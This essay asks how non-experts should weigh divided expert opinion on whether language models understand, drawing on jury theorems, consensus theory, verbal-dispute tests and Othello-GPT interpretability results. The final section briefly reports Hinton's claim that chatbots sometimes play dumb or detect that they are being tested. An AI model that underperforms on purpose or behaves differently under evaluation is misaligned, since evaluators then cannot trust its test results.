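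Experts who discuss a question become less independent, but this is not always a fault, because each of them also learns what the others know. A linguist who has talked to an interpretability researcher, for example, is probably better informed as a result.

All these versions of the theorem assume that everyone votes on the same question. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Respondents to the 2022 survey chose their own definitions of "understand", so they may have been answering several questions with different correct answers, in which case even the 4 to 1 odds would not apply to any single claim.

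### Answers that are more popular than predicted

A majority can also be wrong because it lacks information that a minority has. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city in that state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people doesn't fix the result, because both groups were about equally confident.

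Prelec and colleagues proposed asking people both to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who wrongly answered "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who knew it wasn't expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, so the rule correctly selected "no".

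To see why this should work, suppose people know that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. They don't know which is true, so their predictions average between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the real figure is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though most people said yes.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the art questions, it corrected the majority's tendency to price expensive works too low. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because they all knew that expensive works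 are rare and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter.

The 2022 survey also asked for predictions, so the rule can be applied to it. On whether a text-only model could understand language, 51% agreed and the average prediction was 49%, so "yes" was surprisingly popular by two points. On whether text-only tests can measure understanding, 36% agreed and the average prediction was 47%, so "no" was surprisingly popular by 11 points. In both cases the rule selects the majority answer.

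The two-point difference is too small to rely on. It is well within the survey's margin of error, and correcting for the large share of American respondents would lower agreement to about 45%, which is below the prediction, so the rule would select "no".

The 11-point result looks safer, though guesswork may explain part of it. Uninformed predictions pull the average prediction towards 50%, which makes any lopsided result look surprising. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions push their rule towards the majority's answer. The rule also had less effect when predictions were close to even. In their general knowledge test, the predicted split was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, and the rule reduced errors by only 14%.

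The rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to sample size. If the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best will be wrong. Some people might deliberately underestimate support for the answer they want to win. An answer might also be more popular than predicted because it recently became fashionable and people haven't noticed yet.

The rule is also harder to apply to machine understanding. It works when some people know a relevant fact that others don't, and know that they are in the minority. Someone who says that no text-only model could understand language, because understanding requires consciousness, may know exactly the same facts as their opponents, unlike the person who has heard of Harrisburg.

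### When knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus

Condorcet's theorem takes the experts' reliability as given, but an outsider usually has to start from their agreement and ask what explains it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The experts might instead have been lucky, or a shared bias might have misled them all. They might also be hiding their disagreements. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation, leading American geneticists presented a united front despite major differences over what dose was safe, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

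Miller gives three conditions that together make these other explanations unlikely. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is social calibration, which requires that the experts mean the same thing by their key terms and share basic standards of evidence. Miller's example of a failure is the agreement reached at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one study, delegates could all accept the document because terms such as "reproductive rights" remained open to interpretation.

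Opinion on machine understanding fails this condition. Even if 95% of language researchers had agreed with the 2022 statement, they could have meant different things by it. But Miller does not require experts to agree about everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, and in Miller's view their consensus covers what they share. Similarly, researchers in both camps could accept that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote, and disagree only about whether to call the feature a concept.

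Miller's second condition is apparent consilience of evidence. Several kinds of evidence, gathered by different methods, must seem to support the same conclusion, and the experts must not be ignoring evidence against it. Even a varied group of experts can agree on a mistake, because different influences can lead them to it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. Barry Marshall eventually infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics.

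The evidence on machine understanding comes from many methods, but it doesn't all seem to support one conclusion. LLMs hold long conversations and pass difficult exams, while the model that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan directions gave good routes despite having an inaccurate internal map of the streets.

The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. The evidence looks consilient until someone discovers that tobacco companies funded all of it. Diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a drug trial. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is needed for its own sake. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks sufficiently rigorous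 methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose.

AI research meets this condition only partly. People from many fields and countries study LLMs, but the company that builds a commercial model has far better access to its internal workings than outsiders do. Anthropic's own researchers ran the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, for example. The 2022 survey had the opposite bias, since most respondents were academics. It also included few people living in Asia. Agreement between company researchers and academics in several countries about what a model does would be better evidence than agreement within either group.

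### Criticism and dissent

According to Miller's review, the historian Naomi Oreskes holds that the consensus on human-caused climate change reflects knowledge because the theory has the marks of good science, such as having made successful predictions, drawn on varied evidence and survived attempts to refute it. Miller objects that if these marks are what justify trust, the agreement itself adds nothing, since a theory that had them would deserve belief even if most scientists rejected it. Laypeople can also seldom check whether a theory has these marks.

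In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes puts more weight on the social process of vetting claims. She argues that agreement deserves trust because scientists with different backgrounds and assumptions have tried to find fault with a claim and failed. A layperson can at least find out whether scientists have scrutinized a claim in this way.

Critics often test narrow claims about LLMs. They found that BERT's scores depended on giveaway words, and later work showed that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was less tidy than it had seemed. The broad claims that LLMs do or don't understand also draw plenty of criticism, but much of it comes from people who reject the other side's definition of understanding, so a claim can survive it without having been tested.

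The philosopher Miriam Solomon is more suspicious of agreement. Solomon distinguishes the influence on scientists of a theory's empirical success, such as a correct prediction or a working technology, from influences such as pride, ideology or a taste for simple theories. If rival theories each have successes of their own, some scientists should work on each, roughly in proportion to those successes. A consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes, which is rare. Solomon argues that scientists have often agreed before this point, through an accidental combination of other influences.

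By this standard, the division among language researchers in 2022 may have been healthy. One side could point to models that kept improving as developers made them larger, and the other to tests that those models passed for the wrong reasons. But this doesn't show that 51–49 was the right split, because Solomon's standard is about how scientists distribute their efforts, and answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to a line of research. The standard also applies to rival theories that can succeed or fail, so it is of little use if the two sides mostly disagree about the meaning of "understand".

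Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. They hold that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority the others cannot simply dismiss. Demanding near-unanimity does harm because it discourages scientists from being open about their disagreements.

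### Unanimity and the 95% threshold

A little dissent may make a consensus more convincing. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* starts from the fact that experts make mistakes and feel pressure to conform. If every expert accepts a theory, their agreement may be due to groupthink, in which nearly everyone adopts the majority view without looking at the evidence. A few dissenters make that explanation less likely.

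Dellsén illustrates this with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom are already known to accept a theory. The outsider thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each remaining expert has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The theory then gets the most support when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 gives only about as much support as acceptance by 86. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. Dellsén excludes well-established facts, such as that the Earth is roughly round, because nobody has reason to think experts might be wrong about them.

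Dellsén's argument compares two kinds of very large majority, so it does not show that an even split is good evidence. No survey has found such a majority on machine understanding. If experts were as reliable as those in the example, they would practically never divide 51 to 49. The argument is more useful as a warning about small groups. If everyone at one AI laboratory, or in one linguistics department, gives the same answer about understanding, conformity is a plausible explanation.

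The philosopher of science Peter Vickers argues in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) that a claim is here to stay if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a "scientific fact". Vickers also argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. A short piece by Vickers for Oxford University Press (2022) gives the examples that the Sun is a star and that continents drift.

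The historical claim is difficult to check because, for most of history, nobody counted how many experts agreed. We don't know how many doctors in 1970 would have called the acid theory of ulcers a scientific fact. A critic could cite that theory as a counterexample, and Vickers could reply that support for it probably fell short of 95% or came from too narrow a community.

None of the survey results on understanding, intelligence or consciousness in AI comes close to the threshold. The most lopsided result is from 2020, when 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and leaning against a view is much weaker than calling its denial a scientific fact. But Vickers offers the threshold as a sufficient condition for trusting a claim, not a necessary one, so missing it does not make a claim false or even doubtful. Meeting it would not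 settle the matter for long either, because a 95% consensus that no AI system of 2020 was conscious could be correct and still not apply to any system in use today.

Vickers has also worked on ways to find out when the threshold is met. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes work towards an international network that could survey the world's scientists on an ongoing basis. In an early trial, according to Coda Story, Vickers asked colleagues an open-ended question about the colour of grass. Some answered that colour is an objective property of grass, while others said that only light of certain wavelengths exists. The replies started a lively discussion but were nearly useless as data. Asking scientists "Do LLMs understand?" would probably produce no better data, however many were surveyed.

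### What to believe when experts divide evenly

Suppose experts are split about evenly over whether LLMs understand language, and an outsider can't tell which side is more reliable. The outsider could suspend judgement, be about 50% confident that they do, or disregard how many experts are on each side and judge by the arguments.

Suspending judgement seems modest and fits the calculation in which 327 experts counted as about 10, but interested parties can exploit anyone who does so whenever experts seem divided. In Miller's account, Oreskes and Erik Conway traced much of the apparent controversy over climate change to politically motivated people outside the scientific community. That worry is weaker when the division comes from a survey, as it does here, but the outsider may still have to act. For example, a hospital can't decide whether to let an LLM summarise patients' notes just by having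 no opinion on what the LLM understands. It could, however, measure how often the summaries are wrong and leave the question of understanding open.

A middle credence is more useful for decisions, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands can weigh the consequences of either possibility. But the share of experts who accept a claim is not the probability that it is true. In Condorcet's model, the votes in an exact tie cancel out, so the outsider keeps their starting odds, which need not be 50%. It is also unclear which claim the 50% would apply to. Someone might be 95% sure that a model answers questions about contracts reliably and 2% sure that it has conscious experiences, and the average of the two would describe neither belief.

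Following the arguments gives an outsider the reasons behind the experts' opinions, which a count of those opinions leaves out. One objection is that the outsider is less qualified to judge those reasons. If the experts are all answering the same question, about half of those who studied the arguments reached the wrong conclusion, so an outsider who finds one side persuasive has little reason to trust that reaction. This problem is most serious for technical claims, such as whether a pattern inside a network really represents the state of a game board. It matters less for an argument like Searle's, whose steps most people can follow, although they may be unsure whether to accept the premises.

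The three responses can be combined. An outsider can usually follow the arguments well enough to learn what each side means by "understand", even if they can't tell who is right. They can then suspend judgement on the unqualified sentence "LLMs understand language" and hold separate credences in the more specific claims behind it. For example, before Vafa and colleagues examined their model, it would have been reasonable to hold a middle credence that its good directions came from an accurate map of Manhattan. After they reconstructed the map and found streets that don't exist, that credence was no longer reasonable, regardless of how many experts had expected the map to be accurate.

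## Which parts of the dispute are about facts and which about the word "understand"

People who argue over whether "LLMs understand language" rarely list the claims behind that statement, and an outsider needs to know those claims to judge them separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model can understand what it reads and writes, and Millière and Buckner write that researchers do not agree on how to settle such disputes. The disagreement is partly about what LLMs do and how they work, and partly about what "understand" means.

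*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a dispute that is only about the word "understand". Two imaginary programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other calculates ½*gt*², the formula from physics, and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Dr Benchmark says that the look-up program understands falling objects better, since it scores higher. Dr Decode says that the other program does, since its formula captures how distance depends on time. They agree on all the facts about both programs, so further testing won't settle their disagreement.

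### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers uses a classic example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting from its front to its side and its back. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

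Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in the sentence means. People often can't say what they mean by a word, so he offers a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it almost certainly was.

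The parties can conclude that a new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it, whichever way the answer came out, would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence too.

Suppose two researchers, Maya and Tom, are watching an LLM comment on a chess position. The LLM says that Black's knight must not move because it is shielding the king from a bishop. Maya says the LLM understands the position, and Tom says it doesn't. They ban the word "understand", and also "grasp" and "comprehend", because these would restart the same argument.

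Maya suggests the sentence "The LLM will also explain this correctly in positions unlike any in its training data." Tom doubts it, so they disagree about a fact they could test. But Tom says a pass wouldn't change his mind about whether the LLM understands, because he thinks a large enough stock of patterns could produce the same answers. The test might be interesting, but it wouldn't settle their dispute.

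Tom then suggests the claim "The LLM keeps track of which piece is on each square and uses this to answer." He thinks it is false and Maya thinks it is true, and each would concede if proved wrong. This part of their dispute is factual, and interpretability researchers have methods for investigating it.

Suppose instead that Maya and Tom already agree that the LLM can explain new positions, keeps track of the board and feels nothing. Maya calls this understanding, but Tom won't use the word for anything that has no experiences. They then don't disagree about the LLM, and examining it more closely would waste their time.

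Disputes about sentences work in the same way. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics of language models wrongly assume understanding is a single thing. It considers the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split" and distinguishes three kinds of understanding: within language, of what words refer to, and social. Chalmers would have Maya and Tom replace the disputed word with numbered ones. They could say that a system understands₁ the instruction if it can paraphrase it, understands₂ it if it can recognise a backflip, and understands₃ it if it can tell whether the speaker was serious. They might agree that a model with no access to images has the first ability but not the second, and disagree only about the third. Or they might find a more useful disagreement, such as whether a model that can't recognise a backflip could write safe instructions for gymnasts.

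*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word "understanding" to avoid verbal disputes. It instead examines semantic competence, which has an inferential side (relating words to other words) and a referential side (connecting words to things).

Chalmers argues that once people agree on everything else, the question of what understanding really is, which might seem the most important one, is about how a community uses a word. Someone who knows Pluto's size, orbit and composition but not whether it is really a planet isn't missing another astronomical fact.

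The test has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. Consciousness may be similar. If Maya and Tom disagree about whether an LLM has experiences and ban "conscious", "feel" and "experience", they may run out of words without having shown that their dispute is verbal.

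Agreement can also be merely verbal, if experts all say that LLMs understand language but mean different things by "understand". Before treating a survey's count of those experts as a consensus, one would have to repeat the survey without the word.

### When the argument is over how to use the word

Some arguments about words are worth having because what a word covers can affect people's lives. Chalmers mentions "murder", "torture" and "marriage" as examples. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) study arguments in which people seem to be describing something but are actually arguing for a way of using a word. They call this metalinguistic negotiation.

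In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chilli they are cooking for a party. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They may agree completely about how hot it is, and each statement may be true by the speaker's own standard. They still disagree, because Oscar wants a standard by which this chilli counts as spicy, Callie wants one by which it doesn't, and they can't adopt both. Neither needs to talk about the word "spicy", or even notice that the argument is about it.

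People who argue about whether an AI system understands may mean different things by the word. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine four scientists debating whether a system understands anxiety. One judges by its internal representations, one by its test scores, one by its training history, and one by whether it can feel anxious. They could agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions. The choice between those conclusions could determine whether a clinic may offer the system to patients as a therapist.

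Even if the scientists are only choosing how to use a word, some choices serve people better than others. Suppose the clinic requires therapists to understand anxiety before they see patients alone. Human therapists who do well on exams usually have other abilities too, such as noticing when a patient is hiding something. If the clinic says that a chatbot "understands anxiety" because of its exam results alone, patients will expect those abilities as well and may trust it too much. But if the clinic uses the word so strictly that only conscious beings can understand anxiety, it can't use the word to distinguish a chatbot that handles unusual cases well from one that handles them badly.

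The best way to use the word "understand" may also depend on what the system is for. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that performance matters most for a tool, internal structure matters most for a system that scientists study to learn about the mind, and history and perhaps experience matter most for a therapist or companion.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This is plausible. The clinic's doctors could disagree about whether to use the chatbot without ever saying "understand", because some care more about shortening the waiting list and others about avoiding mistakes. And two editors who share all the same values could still negotiate over how their journal should use "understand". So when a decision depends on the word, it is worth trying to discuss the decision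 without it. The clinic could ask how often the chatbot misses signs of suicidal thoughts, and what rate of misses would be too high.

### What the Othello-GPT experiments found

Tom's sentence about the chessboard replaces the vague word "understand" with something researchers can test. They have tested a very similar claim in a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

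Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to. They did not tell it the rules or that there was a board. They trained one version on most of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top choice was an illegal move 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

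To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another version without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen test games was still only 0.02%.

Next, they looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A more flexible, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of its success came from what Othello-GPT had learned, rather than from the probe working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

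A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify squares by colour, while Othello-GPT records them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever is about to move. Suppose it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply the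 stored number by another that represents whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", it was right 99.6% of the time.

This also gave them a much simpler way to edit the board. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the network's state at some layer, and *d* is the direction that stands for "this square is mine", they replaced *x* with

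*x* + α*d*,

where α controls the size of the change. They did this at every layer in 1,000 test positions, and counted both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed. Without any edit, its predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. Adding the direction cut this to 0.10, and the earlier method had cut it to 0.12. When they erased a disc instead of changing its colour, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

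Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the network doesn't always work out its moves from the board. If it did, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find legal moves by a shortcut, such as checking what surrounds an empty square. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

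Later critics have gone further. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) cites work suggesting that such world models are really collections of learned rules of thumb. By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and different models had learned similar features. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a model that relied on rules of thumb could also have internal features that match the board.

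The experiments refute the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can't form a model of whatever produced them. They are much weaker evidence about what an LLM does with ordinary text, because a complete list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. Gupta and Pruthi report that researchers have found similar evidence of an internal board in language models trained on chess, but Maya and Tom would still have to examine their own LLM.

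Bender and Koller define meaning as a connection between words and something outside language, so the results don't answer their argument either. Othello-GPT's representation of "mine" helps it predict other tokens, and could do so even if no disc or player had ever existed.

### Three levels of understanding in one model

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to describe such findings without giving one overall verdict on whether LLMs understand. They link each of their three levels of understanding to something researchers can look for in a network.

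A model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature responds to the same thing in its many different forms. For example, researchers have found an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes. The feature must also affect the model's behaviour, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

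A model has state-of-the-world understanding when the connections between its features match the facts and change when the facts change. For example, a model that produces "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" would count as understanding this if it did so because it had linked its feature for Jordan to its feature for basketball players, but not if it did so just because those words often occur together.

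Principled understanding requires a model to replace many separate facts with a compact mechanism that generates them. The best evidence that models do this comes from grokking, in which a model suddenly shifts from memorising to solving new problems.

Othello-GPT plausibly reaches the second level, since it tracks a changing board. It is less clear whether it has learned the principle behind legal moves, because it appears to use shortcuts late in the game.

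Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that a single LLM can recall a passage word for word, follow a superficial correlation and use a general principle, sometimes in parallel. Its correct answers could therefore deserve different amounts of trust. If it solves one sum with a general method and another by recalling a similar sum, only the first success is a good reason to expect it to solve the next one.

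Their findings about mechanisms are factual, but calling those mechanisms "understanding" is partly a proposal about how to use the word. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept every experiment they cite and reject all three labels. The proposal has a practical advantage, because each level comes with some idea of when the model is likely to fail.

### Whether a world model is enough

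Gupta and Pruthi argue that understanding does not consist in having a world model, and that a system could have an accurate one and still lack human-level understanding. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their first case comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. A world model that tracked every domino could show that this one stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, and that each neighbour stayed up for the same kind of reason. It would not include the explanation a person would want, which is that the domino falls only if the computer finds a divisor, and 641 has none.

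The second case is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (13 = 4 + 9, for example). Many mathematicians can easily verify it but struggle to understand it. Someone who understood it could pick out the key step, explain why it was natural to try, and outline the strategy.

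Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper in their third case. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can circle an atom's nucleus only in certain fixed orbits. A person could picture the electrons jumping between orbits and still not see that the theory's purpose was to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

An obvious reply is that a better world model would include facts such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a world model can contain anything a critic finds missing, the theory that understanding consists in having one explains little and becomes hard to refute. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to Beckmann and Queloz, whose third level requires an AI model to have found a principle that unifies the facts. The two papers may agree about the domino computer and differ mainly in what they call a "world model".

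The three cases also set a high standard, and Gupta and Pruthi say they deliberately chose ones where the gap was clear. A mathematician who can verify Zagier's proof but not explain its strategy doesn't understand that proof, but nobody would conclude that this person doesn't understand mathematics. Similarly, an LLM that missed the point of one theory should be judged only as not understanding that theory.

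### Reasoning errors that people make too

Sceptics often argue that if changing an irrelevant detail in a problem makes an LLM fail, it was matching patterns and never understood the problem. This argument assumes that people who do understand a problem are less easily misled by such changes.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption by giving 142 people and 46 LLMs the same everyday problems. In one, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Both people and LLMs often got this wrong, but they did well when the soup was on the stove.

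On average, people got 71% of the problems right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. The model whose pattern of errors best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, got only 61%. Across types of problem, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. For example, both people and gemma-4-12b did better when a problem about compass directions mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby painting, although the logic was the same.

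In a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answer, so the human errors were not just carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings.

They also found that some neurons in the LLMs responded mainly to the specific content of a problem and others to its abstract structure. When the researchers disturbed each kind, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were mostly responsible for the LLMs' resemblance to people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and LLMs both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

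This conclusion is less certain for people, because the researchers could not disturb human neurons and the same mistakes can have different causes. The most accurate LLMs also resembled people less. But the results weaken the sceptics' argument. If being thrown off by an irrelevant detail shows that a system doesn't understand, then most people don't understand everyday things such as soup either. A sceptic could argue instead that LLMs are thrown off more often, or by stranger details, but would then need to compare them with real people instead of an ideal reasoner.

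The results also make the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe look less alien. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could correctly state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number, and many who classified it correctly still called it "less even" than 400. They apparently knew the rule but also used a cruder method.

### The questions behind "Do LLMs understand?"

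Without the word "understand", the dispute splits into narrower questions that different experts can answer with different methods. The table lists the main ones.

| Question | Relevant experts | Method | How far settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this LLM answer questions on this subject reliably? | People who evaluate AI systems, with specialists in the subject | Test it on new and reworded questions | Researchers can settle it for one model and one subject, but must repeat the test for each new model |
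| Can training on sequences alone produce a world model? | Interpretability researchers | Read the model's internal state, change it and observe the output | Yes, at least in Othello |
| Does this LLM use an accurate world model for this task? | Interpretability researchers, with specialists in the subject | The same, plus comparing the recovered model with the real world | Open for most tasks; Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan model did not |
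| Does it use general principles or shortcuts? | Interpretability researchers | Trace the mechanism, and test cases where the two would give different answers | Partly; small networks can learn principles, and one model can use both |
| Does it reason as people do? | Psychologists and interpretability researchers | Give both the same problems, then disturb parts of the LLM | Some errors are alike; whether the causes are alike is open |
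| Do its words refer to things in the world? | Philosophers of language and linguists | Argue from theories of reference and from how developers trained it | Disputed, because the theories are |
| Does it have conscious experiences? | Philosophers of mind and consciousness scientists | None that is widely accepted | Open |
| Which of these should count as "understanding"? | No single field; the people affected have a say | Compare what each usage would lead people to expect and do | A choice, which people can make separately for each purpose |

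## Appeals to eminent scientists

People who cite an expert on machine understanding often choose a famous one, whether or not that person studies the question in dispute. *I Believe They're Already Conscious* (Osmar, 2026), published on an advocacy site for AI consciousness, opens with the sentence "Geoffrey Hinton's opinions matter" and uses Hinton's Wikipedia page to explain why. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

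Appealing to an authority is not a mistake in itself. Someone who trusts a bridge because a structural engineer has inspected it is reasoning well. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), the philosopher Douglas Walton set out the form of such arguments:

- E is an expert in a subject that includes the proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, it is plausible that A is true.

The conclusion is provisional. Walton gives six critical questions that a listener can ask, and a bad answer to any of them weakens the argument or defeats it:

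1. How credible is E as an expert? (expertise)
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? (field)
3. What did E assert that implies A? (opinion)
4. Is E personally reliable as a source? (trustworthiness)
5. Is A consistent with what other experts assert? (consistency)
6. Does E base the assertion on evidence? (backup evidence)

Most of these questions overlap with Goldman's five kinds of evidence. The question about opinion is an addition, and it matters whenever a journalist or an admirer has overstated what an expert said. A layperson can answer the question about backup evidence by finding out whether the expert has any and what kind it is, without having to assess it.

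### Hinton's two claims and his reasons for them

In June 2026 Hinton discussed understanding and consciousness with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, and gave different reasons for his claims about each. The episode has separate chapters on the two subjects, according to CEOInterviews, a site that collects interview transcripts.

Geoffrey Hinton dismissed the idea that chatbots produce text without any understanding as "complete nonsense". CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* transcribes his argument: "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question."

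Hinton's argument works better as an inference to the best explanation than as a general rule, since a pocket calculator seems to be a counterexample to the rule. It can answer "What is 7 × 8?" without understanding anything. But Hinton was talking about a system that takes any question, and nobody could have stored all the answers in advance. The best explanation of how it answers so many questions is that it works out what each one asks. This supports understanding as performance and, to some extent, as internal structure, but has no bearing on whether the system feels anything.

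The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had replied to an earlier version of this argument in early 2024, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. He allowed that LLMs might have a shallow kind of understanding but doubted that they had a deep one, which would require a grasp of time, space and causes. ChatGPT had once falsely told a user that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. Marcus suspected that the error came from a mix-up with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Hinton had also said that neural networks store weights, not text. Marcus answered that the weights can hold enough to rebuild long passages, and pointed to about a hundred examples in a lawsuit by The New York Times.

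Hinton and Marcus were both right about storage. A model that recites a newspaper article doesn't necessarily understand it, but reciting can't explain a good answer to a question nobody has asked before. The invented chicken is evidence about the ChatGPT of that time, but only weak evidence about its successors. Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "understanding" means, because Hinton counts the ability to answer questions as understanding and Marcus requires a good deal more.

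Hinton told Kantrowitz, "I believe they're already conscious." Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* gives his main reason as the way chatbots behave during tests. They sometimes play dumb or ask the researchers whether this is a test. The researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of being tested, which Hinton said means "conscious" in everyday speech. He repeated the argument to The Telegraph in October. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, quotes him as saying that being conscious and being aware are "pretty much the same thing".

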